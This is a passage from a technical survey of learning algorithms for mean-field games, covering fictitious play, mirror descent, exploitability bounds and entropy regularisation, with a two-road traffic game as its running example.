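The proof above depends on noise, which smooths both u and m. Without it, u can have kinks and the density can be irregular. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo handle the case without noise by describing the population through the paths its members follow from time 0 to T. A belief is then a distribution over paths, which is a strategy distribution in the sense used earlier. In each round, players at every starting point take an optimal path against the current belief, and the resulting distribution of paths is included in the average.

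The potential becomes a function of the distribution of paths, and its derivative in the direction of a path equals that path's cost to a player. The gap used in the proof is now the average cost of the paths in the belief minus the lowest cost available, and it tends to zero for the same reasons as before.

Players who averaged only the flows would choose the same paths, because the cost of a path depends on the other players only through the flow. In this game, someone who knows the equilibrium flow can also work out the strategy distribution, because almost every starting point has exactly one lowest-cost path against a given flow. The traffic counter in the two-road game does not give enough information to do this.

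The version without noise also works for a finite population. N players start at points whose distribution approaches m₀ as N grows. In every round, each player takes an optimal path against the average of all the paths the players have taken so far, including its own. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo first keep N fixed and let the number of rounds go to infinity. The gap again tends to zero, so in any limit each player uses only paths that are optimal against the limiting distribution.

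This limit isn't a Nash equilibrium of the N-player game, because the players ignore their own effect on the distribution. The two-road game illustrates the size of the error. With ten drivers who ignore their own effect, the average share on A approaches 0.65. In the Nash equilibrium where all ten randomise in the same way, each takes A with probability 0.611, since a driver who joins A adds a tenth of all the traffic to it. With a thousand drivers, the equilibrium probability is 0.6496.

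N goes to infinity only after this. The limits for finite N approach equilibria of the mean-field game, and under monotonicity they approach the unique one. More precisely, for any tolerance, if the population is large enough, the players' average comes within that tolerance of equilibrium after enough rounds and stays there. The number of rounds needed may depend on N, and the theorem gives no bound on it, so the theorem does not show that large populations learn as quickly as small ones.

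### Monotonicity instead of a potential

Many games lack the symmetry that a potential requires. Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, showed that monotonicity can replace the potential. The games are anonymous, meaning a player's cost depends on its own action and the distribution of everybody's actions. They have a continuum of players, who may have different actions available. In a mean-field game without noise, for example, a player's actions are the paths that begin at its own starting point.

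The theorem assumes that costs are monotone and vary regularly with the action and the distribution, and that almost every player has a unique best response to every distribution. Both the belief and the actual play then converge to the only equilibrium.

Without a potential, the proof follows the exploitability of the average directly. Call it φₙ after n rounds. Hadikhanloo shows that

φₙ₊₁ − φₙ ≤ −φₙ/(n + 1) + εₙ/n,

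where εₙ tends to zero. The first term on the right comes from averaging, because the belief moves 1/(n + 1) of the way to a best response. The belief's movement also changes the costs, and this is where monotonicity comes in. Actions that have just gained weight in the belief become more expensive relative to the rest, so the advantage of the latest best response shrinks further. The error εₙ measures how much the best response itself changes between rounds. Uniqueness makes it small, since without uniqueness even an unchanged belief could lead to two very different responses.

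Multiplying the inequality by n + 1 shows that nφₙ grows by at most 2|εₙ| per round. So φₙ is at most φ₁/n plus twice the average size of the errors, and it tends to zero because the errors do. The argument gives no general rate of convergence, because the errors may shrink slowly.

Hadikhanloo applied the theorem to monotone mean-field games without noise, on ordinary space instead of the torus. Best responses are less often unique when there are finitely many states, because ties are common. In *Finite mean field games*, Hadikhanloo and Silva (2018) let players choose the probabilities of moving to each state and assume that the best probabilities are always unique. One way to ensure this is to add a cost ε log p(y) for moving to state y with probability p(y). The average of this cost is lowest when the player randomises evenly. Under monotonicity, strategies and flows both converge to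 the unique equilibrium.

Adding this cost to the two-road game, with ε = 0.05, makes the change visible. If drivers believe that a share m̄ takes A, each of them takes A with probability

1 / (1 + exp((m̄ − 0.65)/0.05)).

Suppose everyone takes B on the first day. Under fictitious play, the shares on A over the first seven days are

0, 1.00, 0.95, 0.50, 0.68, 0.62, 0.62.

Daily traffic now settles down, which it never did before, but the equilibrium shifts from 0.65 to about 0.625 because drivers also value randomising. Averaging is still necessary. If drivers respond only to yesterday's traffic, it keeps swinging between nearly everyone on A and nearly everyone on B.

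Hadikhanloo and Silva also asked whether finite games approximate continuous ones. They placed a game without noise on a grid of times and positions and refined the grid. Under two main conditions, every limit of the finite games' equilibria is an equilibrium of the continuous game. The spacing in position must shrink faster than the spacing in time, so that players on the grid can choose nearly any velocity. The weight ε must also vanish fast enough for the preference for randomising to disappear. The result applies to exact equilibria of each finite game, so it does not cover learning that stops after a limited number of rounds before the grid is refined.

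### Fictitious play as a Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, also known as the conditional gradient method, minimises a convex function over a convex set. At each step, it replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set where the approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. It reproduces fictitious play when applied to the potential of the two-road game, because the linear approximation is lowest when everyone takes the road that looks faster.

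Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, established the same correspondence for continuous games with noise. Others had already made the connection for potential games with a discrete structure. The generalised conditional gradient method linearises only the crowd part of the potential and leaves the movement cost as it is. Minimising the result is one player's control problem against the current guess, so the solution is the best response. Moving 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the best response gives fictitious play. The paper proves that, with the larger step 2/(n + 2), the potential's distance from its minimum falls like 1/n and exploitability falls like 1/√n.

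Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2022), in a later paper with the same title, obtained faster rates for monotone potential games with noise. Let Dₙ be the amount by which the potential exceeds its minimum after n steps. A step of size δ towards the best response satisfies, for a suitable constant C,

Dₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − δ + Cδ²) Dₙ.

The term Cδ² comes from overshooting. It multiplies Dₙ because the best response gets closer to the guess as the guess improves, so the overshoot shrinks too. For steps of size p/(n + p), applying the inequality repeatedly shows that Dₙ falls like 1/nᵖ. Fictitious play is the case p = 1, so its rate is 1/n. Exploitability falls at the same rate as Dₙ, and the error in the flow falls like √Dₙ, which is 1/√n for fictitious play.

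The value of p determines how quickly players forget earlier rounds. With p = 1, all rounds have equal weight, so poor early responses stay in the average. With p = 2, the weight of a round grows in proportion to its number. Larger values discount the early rounds more, but the constant in front of the rate also grows quickly with p.

Lavigne and Pfeiffer tested this on a game in which players head for a common area of a two-dimensional torus and are penalized for moving in the same direction as the crowd. Some players avoid the penalty by going around the torus in the opposite direction. The table gives the computing time needed to bring exploitability below each of two thresholds.

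| Step size | Seconds to reach 0.001 | Seconds to reach 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (fictitious play) | 346 | 3,379 |
| p = 2 | 27 | 85 |
| p = 5 | 11 | 17 |
| p = 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Based on current exploitability | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Numerical search for the best step | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The times fit the theory well. Reducing exploitability to a tenth of its value multiplies the time by about ten for fictitious play, as a rate of 1/n implies, and by about three with p = 2, close to the square root of ten.

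The last two rows use steps that adapt to the state of the game. For these, Lavigne and Pfeiffer proved that Dₙ falls by at least a fixed proportion in every round, which is faster than any power of 1/n. Such steps are useful for computing an equilibrium, but less plausible as a description of how a population learns. Every player would have to use the same step, and they would need to know the potential or the exploitability of the population's average strategy to choose it.

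These rates are compatible with the exponential lower bound that Panageas and colleagues proved for fictitious play in potential games. In their games, players share a payoff that does not give a convex potential, and best responses jump between actions. In the mean-field games here, the potential is convex, and noise and curved movement costs make the best response change smoothly.

### Errors from the rounds and from the grid

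A computer solves the two equations on a grid and stops after finitely many rounds, and both introduce errors. Nakamura and Saito (2026), in *On the convergence rates of generalized conditional gradient method*, gave the first explicit bound on the two errors combined. They consider games with noise and quadratic movement costs, in which a given current may also carry the players along. A player's cost can depend on the density at exactly that player's position, which the original theorem excluded.

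They first use a change of variables, the Cole-Hopf transformation, that makes the backward equation linear. If the spacing is Δt in time and Δx in position, the error in the estimated flow after n rounds is at most

C₁(n) [(Δt)^(η/2) + (Δx)^η] + C₂/(n + k₁)^(s/r).

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, s is positive, r is larger than the dimension of the space, and k₁ is a constant set by the choice of step size. If the solution is smooth enough, the bracketed term improves to Δt + (Δx)².

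The factor C₁(n) grows with the number of rounds n. Nakamura and Saito show that it grows no faster than a power of n, and in many practical cases it grows like log n. On a fixed grid, further rounds reduce the second term but eventually raise the total bound. To guarantee a given accuracy, one can choose enough rounds to make the second term small, and then a grid fine enough for that number of rounds.

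Their analysis needs a potential as well as monotonicity, because it measures progress by how far the potential is above its minimum. Another analysis, which uses no potential, also gives a rate for the continuous equations, but only when the crowd affects costs weakly enough. If the crowd cost is c·min(m(x)^α, β), with α at least 1 and β a cap on the cost, that analysis requires a small c, while a potential exists for every c.

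## Convergence in monotone games and how the error is measured, from 2019

When a monotone game has no potential, a convergence proof has to track another quantity that shrinks as players learn. Hadikhanloo used exploitability for this in games without noise. In 2020, Perrin and colleagues extended this to games with noise and proposed exploitability as a general measure of error for mean-field games.

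### Measuring error without knowing the equilibrium

Until then, numerical work had mostly reported distances, such as the distance between the computed flow and the equilibrium flow. Measuring that distance requires knowing the equilibrium, and few games have an explicit solution. The distance between the flows of successive rounds can always be computed, but a small value doesn't show that the flow is converging. Fictitious play moves the average by only about 1/n in round n, so this distance shrinks even in games where the average never settles, such as rock-paper-scissors when a loss subtracts more points than a win adds.

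Exploitability depends only on the game and the strategy π. One forward pass gives the flow M(π), and one backward pass gives the lowest cost a single player could achieve against that flow.

In the two-road game, suppose each driver takes A with probability 1/2. A then takes 30 minutes and B takes 39, so drivers average 34.5 minutes. A driver who always took A would save 4.5 minutes, so the exploitability is 0.075 hours. It falls to 0.02 hours (72 seconds) when the share of drivers taking A is 3/5, and to about 0.011 hours (40 seconds) when the share is 2/3. These calculations use 0.65 only as the travel time on B in hours, so an analyst could do them without knowing the equilibrium share.

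Some earlier work used a similar measure but computed it from every possible state at every time. Perrin and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to states that players rarely reach. Their version averages over the paths that players follow.

Exploitability is an average, so it can be small even when a few players could save a lot. In *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019) showed that if exploitability is at most ε², then at least a share 1 − ε of the population, counted by starting position, can save no more than ε. For instance, if exploitability is 0.01, at most one player in ten could save more than 0.1.

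### Why exploitability falls like 1/t

The theorem of Perrin and colleagues covers games in which the population does not affect transitions and the cost is c₀(x, a) + f(x, μ), with f monotone. Rounds follow one another so quickly that learning time t is continuous. Let νₙ(x, a) be the share of the population that is in state x and takes action a at time n of the game. Under fictitious play, the average ν̄ moves towards the best response's distribution ν^BR at the rate

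dν̄/dt = (ν^BR − ν̄)/t.

Dividing ν̄ₙ(x, a) by the average share of players in x gives the visit-weighted mixture π̄, the strategy that produces this average.

A player's expected cost is the sum of ν times the cost of each state and action, so the exploitability of π̄ is

φ = Σ [ν̄ₙ(x, a) − νₙ^BR(x, a)] [c₀(x, a) + f(x, μ̄ₙ)], summed over n, x and a.

As t grows, the average moves towards the best response, which by itself reduces φ at the rate φ/t. The best response changes too, but this has no first-order effect because its cost is already at a minimum. What remains is the change in crowd costs. Since μ̄ − μ^BR equals −t dμ̄/dt, the total is

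dφ/dt = −φ/t − t Σ (dμ̄ₙ(x)/dt) (df(x, μ̄ₙ)/dt), summed over n and x.

Monotonicity enters only here. Apply the Lasry-Lions inequality to the average flow at t and at a slightly later time t + τ, divide by τ², and let τ shrink to zero. The inequality then makes the last sum zero or positive. Roughly, the states that are filling up are also becoming more expensive, and these are the states the best response favours. It follows that dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t, so tφ never increases and

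φ(t) ≤ φ(1)/t.

Exploitability falls faster than this bound in the two-road game. If everyone starts on B at t = 1, the average share on B is 1/t until it reaches 0.35 at t = 2.86. Exploitability is zero from then on, although the bound at t = 2.86 is still 0.23 hours. But in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the monotonicity sum is zero and exploitability equals φ(1)/t, so no rate faster than 1/t can hold for all monotone games.

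When play happens in separate rounds, the average can overshoot. In the two-road sequence described earlier, the average goes from 2/3 after three rounds back to 1/2 after four, and exploitability rises from 0.011 to 0.075. Perrin and colleagues conjecture a rate of 1/√t in this setting. Their conjecture resembles Karlin's for two-player zero-sum games, which Daskalakis and Pan disproved for the case where ties are broken unfavourably. A proof may therefore need some condition on ties.

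Their experiments with separate rounds came closer to 1/t. In one, players on a ring of 100 positions had 15 time steps to get near a beach bar while avoiding crowded spots. They started evenly spread around the ring and ended up concentrated near the bar. Exploitability fell at about 1/t when the program computed exact best responses by dynamic programming. It fell more slowly with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The same pattern appeared in a second game, which the theorem does not cover. Players in that game were penalized for being far from the crowd's average position, which makes the monotonicity sum negative.

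Perrin and colleagues also proved the 1/t rate for games without a final time in which players discount future costs. A later extension, *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025), shows that fictitious play converges under the Lasry-Lions condition in games where players decide when to stop and an added term rewards randomising.

### Common noise

So far, randomness has affected each player separately, which made the flow predictable. Common noise affects all players at once. Suppose rain adds 0.2 hours to the trip on road A, and drivers know the weather before they choose. The equilibrium share of drivers on A is then 0.65 on dry days and 0.45 on wet days, so a driver needs a separate belief for each.

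Perrin and colleagues handle the general case by letting strategies and flows depend on the whole history of common shocks up to time n. For each history, fictitious play averages the flows that past strategies produce. The derivation above works for each history separately, and weighting the results by the histories' probabilities again gives dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t. This was the first convergence proof for a learning rule in mean-field games with common noise.

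The averages include histories that did not occur. In every round, the algorithm computes what drivers would do in both kinds of weather, but real commuters would observe wet-day traffic only when it rained. The number of histories also grows exponentially with the number of shocks, which limits how large a game a computer can handle.

In a version of the beach game with 30 time steps, the bar closed halfway through with probability 0.5. Players began to move away from the bar before the halfway point, then spread out evenly if it closed or returned if it stayed open. Exploitability again fell faster with exact best responses than with Q-learning. When the bar could close at any step in the first half, the crowd was more spread out from the start.

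### Best responses that are only approximate

In a large game, players may be unable to find an exact best response. Elie and colleagues asked how good an approximate one must be. They studied monotone games without noise, in which players choose how far to move at each step and pay a curved movement cost. Let ℓᵢ be the extra cost of the response in round i, compared with the exact best response to the same belief. Let dᵢ be the distance between the flows that these two responses produce. After n rounds, exploitability is at most

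C/n + (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + (C/n) Σ dᵢ, summed over i from 1 to n,

for some constant C. Errors enter only through their averages, so small constant errors leave a small exploitability, and errors that tend to zero leave none.

The difficulty is that a small ℓᵢ does not guarantee a small dᵢ, because two strategies can cost almost the same and take players to very different places. Guarantees for reinforcement learning usually limit only the extra cost. Elie and colleagues therefore proved another bound, which replaces dᵢ with the distance between the flows of successive approximate responses:

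ℓₙ + C/n + (C/n) Σ d(μ̂ⁱ⁺¹, μ̂ⁱ⁺²) + (1/n) Σ (i + 1)ℓᵢ.

Here μ̂ⁱ is the flow produced by the approximate response in round i. The factor i + 1 gives later errors more weight. It arises because the proof tracks the gap between the average strategy and the latest approximate response. When a better response follows a poor one, that gap can widen by ℓᵢ in a single round, while averaging closes only about 1/(i + 1) of the gap.

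Under this bound, exploitability tends to zero if nℓₙ tends to zero and the approximate response varies continuously with the belief. An error of 1/n² in round n is therefore small enough, but an error of 1/n is not. For one fast version of Q-learning, Elie and colleagues estimate that the number of training steps needed to reach the required accuracy grows faster than n². Round 100 would need over 10,000 times as many steps as round 1, and the response would still not be guaranteed to vary continuously with the belief.

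These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose one driver in ten misreads the forecast every day and takes the slower road. The share on A is then 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 1 or 0, and the average still converges to 0.65. If four in ten do so, the share on A cannot exceed 0.6. The average settles at 0.6, with an exploitability of 0.02 hours, which is also the average time lost to the mistakes.

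Elie and colleagues tested the method on a ring where players preferred some positions and avoided crowds. They computed responses with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which represents the strategy with a neural network, and trained it on 30,000 simulated paths of 300 steps. The errors in the distribution and the strategy both decreased over 90 rounds of fictitious play. The theorem did not apply because the players' movements were noisy. The errors were also inexact, because they were measured against the known solution of a continuous-time game without discounting.

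### Online mirror descent

Under fictitious play, the population jumps to a best response and the average smooths out the jumps. Online mirror descent changes the strategy itself gradually. Hadikhanloo had proved that a version of it converges in monotone games without noise whose costs are convex in a player's path. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, developed it for games with noise and finitely many states. A round has four steps:

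1. Run the population forwards under the current strategy π to get its flow.
2. Work backwards to find Qₙ(x, a), the expected cost from time n onwards for a player who takes action a in state x and then follows π.
3. Add Qₙ(x, a) to a running total Yₙ(x, a), which starts at zero.
4. Choose each action in the next round with probability proportional to exp(−αYₙ(x, a)).

The last step is a softmax, which turns the totals into probabilities and favours actions that have had low costs over all rounds so far. The step size α sets how strongly it favours them.

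In the two-road game, every round multiplies the odds of taking A by exp(α(0.65 − m)). With α = 2, the shares on A over the first seven days are

0.50, 0.57, 0.61, 0.63, 0.64, 0.64, 0.65.

Daily traffic converges to the equilibrium, rather than to the 0.625 reached with Hadikhanloo and Silva's randomised responses, because the odds keep changing as long as one road is faster. Large steps can still prevent convergence. With α = 10, the share eventually swings between about 0.42 and 0.88.

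The convergence theorem concerns continuous learning time. Let π* be an equilibrium with flow μ*. The proof measures how far π is from π* by

H = Σ μ*ₙ(x) π*ₙ(a | x) log[π*ₙ(a | x)/πₙ(a | x)], summed over n, x and a.

The softmax makes the logarithm of each action's probability fall at the rate Qₙ(x, a), apart from a term that is the same for all actions in x. Substituting this into H gives

dH/dt = J(π*, M(π)) − J(π, M(π)).

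So H falls at the rate at which one player could save by switching to the equilibrium strategy in the current crowd. To show that this saving is never negative, Perolat and colleagues write it as the sum of two parts:

- J(π, μ*) − J(π*, μ*), which cannot be negative because π* is a best response to μ*
- J(π, M(π)) + J(π*, μ*) − J(π, μ*) − J(π*, M(π)), which cannot be negative because the game is monotone

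The latest strategy converges to the set of equilibria if the monotonicity part is positive whenever the two flows differ and zero otherwise. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2022) sketch the final step in *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent*. If H stayed above some positive level, the saving would stay above a positive level too, and H would fall below its lower limit in finite time.

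This argument gives no rate of convergence, because the saving could be very small compared with H. They point out that convergence would be exponential if the monotonicity part were at least a fixed fraction of H. The two-road game has this property near equilibrium, where the saving is (m − 0.65)² and H is about 2.2 times as large.

### How the two methods compare

| | Fictitious play | Online mirror descent |
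|---|---|---|
| Computed in each round | Best response to the average flow | Cost of each action under the current strategy |
| Kept between rounds | Latest and average strategies and flows | Totals of action costs, current flow |
| What converges | Average strategy | Latest strategy |
| Rate in continuous time | 1/t | None in general |
| Monotonicity needed | Weak | Strict when flows differ |

If players know the rules of the game, a round takes about as long with either method. Both make one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass either picks the lowest-cost action in each state or averages over actions. Mirror descent helps more when players learn from samples, because they only have to estimate the cost of their current strategy, whereas finding a best response means solving a full learning problem.

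The difference in the last row of the table matters in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. In this game, both terms that could lower H are zero, so H stays constant and mirror descent circles the equilibrium forever. Under fictitious play, the average strategy still converges to the equilibrium.

*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that mirror descent's average regret falls like 1/t in any mean-field game of this kind, monotone or not. Regret is the amount a player would have saved by using the best single strategy in every round. Low regret does not imply equilibrium, however. In a one-shot game, continuous-time mirror descent is the replicator dynamic, whose time average approaches the Shapley triangle in rock-paper-scissors where a loss outweighs a win. On that triangle, no single action would have earned more than 0 against past play, yet the average strategy's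 exploitability never falls below 2/7. Monotonicity rules this out when crowd costs are linear in the distribution, because it ensures that the average strategy's exploitability is no larger than the average regret.

Perolat and colleagues compared the methods on four kinds of game, all with a cost for being in a crowd:

- **Random games.** These had 2,000 or 20,000 states and 10 or 20 actions, with five games of each size. Mirror descent with α = 0.1 was consistently faster than fictitious play, while α = 1 was sometimes unstable.
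- **Evacuation of a building.** The crowd had 10,000 time steps to leave 20 floors, each a grid of 200 by 200 with two staircases in opposite corners. Counting each position at each time as a state gives 8 billion states. Mirror descent needed 0.21 terabytes of memory and fictitious play 0.42.
- **A moving attraction.** Players on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 followed a point that repeatedly moved in one of four random directions. The histories of this common noise raised the number of states to 273 billion. Mirror descent needed 5 terabytes, and the comparison with fictitious play used a smaller version.
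- **A chase.** Four populations pursued one another in a cycle, and mirror descent reached a lower exploitability.

These were record sizes for mean-field games at the time. The speed comparison for the building is less convincing, because the stated settings give the newest best response a weight of only 0.00001/(t + 2) in round t, compared with roughly 1/t in ordinary fictitious play. With weights that small, the average strategy would hardly move in a thousand rounds. A variant with a constant weight of 0.001 did better, but mirror descent still outperformed it.

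### Convergence of the latest strategy in separate rounds

Convergence of the latest strategy matters most when a neural network represents it, because averaging two networks' parameters generally does not average their strategies. Fictitious play therefore needs an additional method to compute the average strategy. The theorem for mirror descent avoids averaging but assumes continuous time. In October 2024, *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* still described the known results for separate rounds as covering only the average strategy, in games with an added penalty.

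Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, proved that the strategies played in successive rounds converge to an equilibrium under weak monotonicity. Their proximal-point method penalizes players for departing from the previous round's strategy, and the equilibrium of this modified game becomes the next strategy. The penalty is zero once strategies stop changing, so the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, this method makes play spiral inwards instead of circling.

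The drawback is that every round requires solving a whole game. Isobe and colleagues do this with a version of mirror descent. If λ is the weight of the extra cost and η is a small enough step size, each inner step multiplies the distance to the modified equilibrium, measured in the same way as H, by at most 1 − λη/2, so the inner loop converges exponentially fast. A practical version stops this loop early, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

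### Learning a model of the moving crowd

The largest games above had billions of states, but still finitely many. In a continuous space, a computer cannot store a strategy or a flow as a table. Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, address this with a form of fictitious play called DEDA-FP, short for Density-Enhanced Deep-Average Fictitious Play. It trains three neural models in each round:

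1. Deep reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to a simulated population that follows the average strategy.
2. A second network learns the average strategy. The program records times, states and actions from every best response so far and trains the network to predict the action from the time and state.
3. A third model learns the population's distribution at each moment of the game.

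The training in step 2 approximates the visit-weighted mixture π̄. Every past response contributes the same number of records, so its influence in each state depends on how often it visits that state.

For step 3, DEDA-FP uses a conditional normalizing flow. This model draws random points from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and moves them through a sequence of reversible transformations that depend on the time n. The moved points simulate the crowd. Because the transformations are reversible, the program can trace any position x back to its starting point z. The density at x is the density at z multiplied by the factor by which the transformations compress space around z.

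Such a formula is useful when the cost depends on the density at the player's exact position. A finite sample of simulated players does not determine this density. The usual solution is to replace each player with a small bell curve and add up the curves, but this changes the game, because players then also respond to crowds nearby.

Magnino and colleagues extend the analysis of Elie and colleagues to bound exploitability by the errors of the three models. The bound uses the averages of the errors in the average strategy and the population model. Errors in the best response are again multiplied by i + 1, so if they stay constant, the bound grows with the number of rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees a good result only if the reinforcement learning becomes more accurate from round to round, and no theory yet ensures this for deep networks.

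Magnino and colleagues tested DEDA-FP on three games, with four runs each. The first was a continuous version of the beach game. In the second, players headed for a target while staying close to the crowd's average position. In the third, players started in a corner of one of four connected rooms and spread out to avoid one another over 20 time steps. They compared DEDA-FP with a version that only stored all past best responses and with one that learned the average strategy but not the distribution.

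All three methods reached similar exploitability, so the population model did not make the strategy worse. In the beach game, the model produced a smoother distribution of players around the bar. In the four-rooms game, it generated 5,000 paths more than ten times as fast as the alternatives.

The exploitability figures are estimates. Calculating exploitability requires knowing the lowest cost a player could achieve by deviating, and in these games the program has to search for it by reinforcement learning. If the search misses the best deviation, the estimate is too low. Magnino and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation depends on approximations, and they leave games with common noise to future work.

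## Learning without monotonicity or a potential, from 2019

The convergence proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent require the game to be monotone or to have a potential, and many games meet neither condition. In an epidemic, for example, the population affects each player's risk of infection, but the theorems for monotone games mostly assume that the population does not affect transitions between states. Since 2019, researchers have looked for other conditions under which learning converges, modified games so that it does, or accepted solutions weaker than a mean-field equilibrium.

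### When plain iteration converges

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, studied advertisers who bid repeatedly for space on web pages without knowing what a click is worth. An advertiser's chance of winning depends on everyone's bids, so the mean field here is the joint distribution of states and actions. In plain iteration, as with drivers who respond to yesterday's traffic, the flow from each round becomes the next belief. Three constants limit how far apart two different beliefs can be after one round:

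- d₁ is the largest factor by which the distance between two best responses can exceed the distance between the beliefs behind them.
- d₂ is the corresponding factor from strategies to the flows they produce.
- d₃ covers the direct effect of the belief on the new flow when the strategy stays the same, which arises if the population affects transitions.

One round multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most d₁d₂ + d₃. If this number is below one, the map is a contraction, so the game has exactly one equilibrium and plain iteration converges to it from any starting belief. With a factor of 0.8, ten rounds cut the error to about a tenth of its initial size. The argument does not require monotonicity or a potential.

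The problem is d₁. Cui and Koeppl (2021) proved in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in a game with finitely many states, actions and time steps, the map is either constant or not a contraction, provided that players choose their best response from a finite list. The usual rules do this, since they pick one of the best actions or divide the probability equally among them. A finite list of strategies produces finitely many flows, so if two beliefs lead to different flows, the flow must jump somewhere between those beliefs. At a jump, no finite constant can bound the change in the flow relative to the change in belief. Cui and Koeppl add that plain iteration might still converge without a contraction, although it does not in the two-road game.

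Guo and colleagues had noticed the same instability. If two actions are worth exactly the same, an even-handed rule gives each a probability of 1/2, but if one becomes worse by any amount at all, its probability drops to zero. Their algorithm, GMF-Q, therefore uses a softmax, which changes the probabilities smoothly. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the value of every action against the current belief by Q-learning.
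2. Turn the values into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Simulate the population under this strategy for one step.
4. Round the resulting distribution to the nearest point on a finite grid.

The grid is there because a softmax is close to a best response only when the best action is clearly better than the next best. The gap between the two actions' values can be arbitrarily small across all possible beliefs, but it has a positive minimum on a finite grid, so a sharp enough softmax is close to a best response at every grid point.

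In an auction with ten budget levels and ten possible bids, GMF-Q settled after about ten rounds. A version without the softmax kept fluctuating even with 10,000 learning steps per round. But the convergence theorem assumes that exact best responses satisfy d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1, and few finite games meet this condition, according to Cui and Koeppl's result.

### Entropy regularisation and its bias

Cui and Koeppl's remedy is to change the game by adding a cost η log[π(a | x)/q(a | x)] for taking action a in state x, where q is a reference strategy, called the prior, and η is the temperature. The added cost makes the best response unique, with each action's probability proportional to q(a | x) exp(−Q(x, a)/η), where Q is the expected remaining cost, including the added one. When the prior gives all actions equal probability, the added cost amounts to the preference for randomising that Hadikhanloo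 and Silva used with fictitious play, though Cui and Koeppl use it to make averaging unnecessary.

In the two-road game with η = 0.3, drivers who saw a share m on road A yesterday take A today with probability

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp((m − 0.65)/0.3)).

If everyone takes B on the first day, the shares on A over eight days are

0, 0.90, 0.30, 0.76, 0.41, 0.69, 0.47, 0.65.

The swings shrink, and from the nineteenth day the share stays within one percentage point of 0.568. Plain iteration now converges, but the limit is not an equilibrium under the original travel times. At 0.568, road A takes about 34 minutes and B takes 39, so a driver who always took A would save about two minutes on average.

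The slope of the response explains both effects. A small change in m changes m′ by m′(1 − m′)/η times as much, and this factor is at most 1/(4η), so any temperature above 0.25 gives a contraction. But a higher temperature makes the response less sensitive to real differences between the roads as well as to yesterday's traffic, so it pulls the resting point towards an even split.

| Temperature η | Resting share on A | Exploitability there | Plain iteration |
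|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 61 seconds | Swings between 0.03 and 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 101 seconds | Swings between 0.23 and 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.568 | 128 seconds | Converges |
| 1 | 0.530 | 203 seconds | Converges quickly |

Cui and Koeppl prove both halves of this trade in general. Iteration converges if

η > |A|(|A| − 1) K_Q K_Ψ q²max / (2q²min),

where |A| is the number of actions, K_Q limits how fast action costs change with the belief, K_Ψ limits how fast the flow changes with the strategy, and qmax and qmin are the largest and smallest probabilities in the prior. In the other direction, as η tends to zero, the equilibria of the modified game become approximate equilibria of the original game with many players. Nothing guarantees that one temperature is both high enough for the first result and low enough for the second. The bound is also cautious. In the two-road game it asks for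 η above 1, four times what is needed.

A contraction has only one fixed point, so in a game with several equilibria the temperature must be high enough to remove all but one. In the example of the two messaging services, where people prefer a service when others use it, every starting belief leads to an even split at η = 0.6. Under fictitious play, even the smallest disturbance leads away from that equilibrium.

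One way to reduce the bias is damping, which Laurière and colleagues describe as a simple modification of plain iteration. If drivers move their belief a quarter of the way towards yesterday's traffic, iteration converges in the two-road game even at η = 0.05, where the exploitability is only 34 seconds.

The other is Cui and Koeppl's prior descent. Players iterate to the equilibrium of the modified game, then make that equilibrium the new prior and start again. The added cost then penalises departures from the last equilibrium instead of from an even split. In the two-road game at η = 0.3, the successive equilibria are 0.568, 0.605, 0.625 and 0.636, and they continue towards 0.65. Isobe and colleagues later proved that the proximal-point method, which uses the same idea, converges in monotone games.

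In an epidemic game, the best fixed temperature left an average exploitability of about 0.281, and prior descent reduced it to about 0.068. Of the games in which Cui and Koeppl tried fictitious play without regularisation, it converged to the equilibrium only in the simplest, a choice between left and right. Adding regularisation improved its results in the others. Regularisation failed in their largest game, in which taxis look for passengers. Most states in that game require one specific action, so a uniform prior performs very badly, and no temperature gave both convergence and a good strategy.

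Regularisation has a further limit in games without an end, where players look for a distribution that stays constant over time. *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games* (2020) gives the contraction constant for one such setting as

K_H = (3K₁/2)(1 + K_H₁/ρ).

Here K₁ measures how sensitive transitions are, K_H₁ measures how sensitive action values are to the belief, and ρ is the strength of the regularisation. Raising ρ brings the constant down towards 3K₁/2 but never below it, so the bound gives no guarantee when K₁ is 2/3 or more. Cui and Koeppl avoid this problem because their games start from the same distribution in every round. At a very high temperature, players ignore their beliefs and produce the same flow every time.

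### Games with ordered strategies

Coordination makes a game non-monotone in the Lasry-Lions sense, but the strategies can have an order such that a player's best response is higher when they expect others to play higher strategies. For example, if withdrawing money earlier counts as a higher strategy, players want to withdraw earlier when they expect others to do so.

A bank run is a simple case. Suppose 10% of depositors need their money today whatever happens. Another 20% withdraw if they expect more than 5% of depositors to withdraw, another 30% withdraw if they expect more than half to, and the remaining 40% never do. If everyone first expects no withdrawals, 10% withdraw. Everyone then expects 10% next time, so 30% withdraw, and the share stays at 30% from then on. If everyone first expects all depositors to withdraw, 60% do, and the share stays at 60%.

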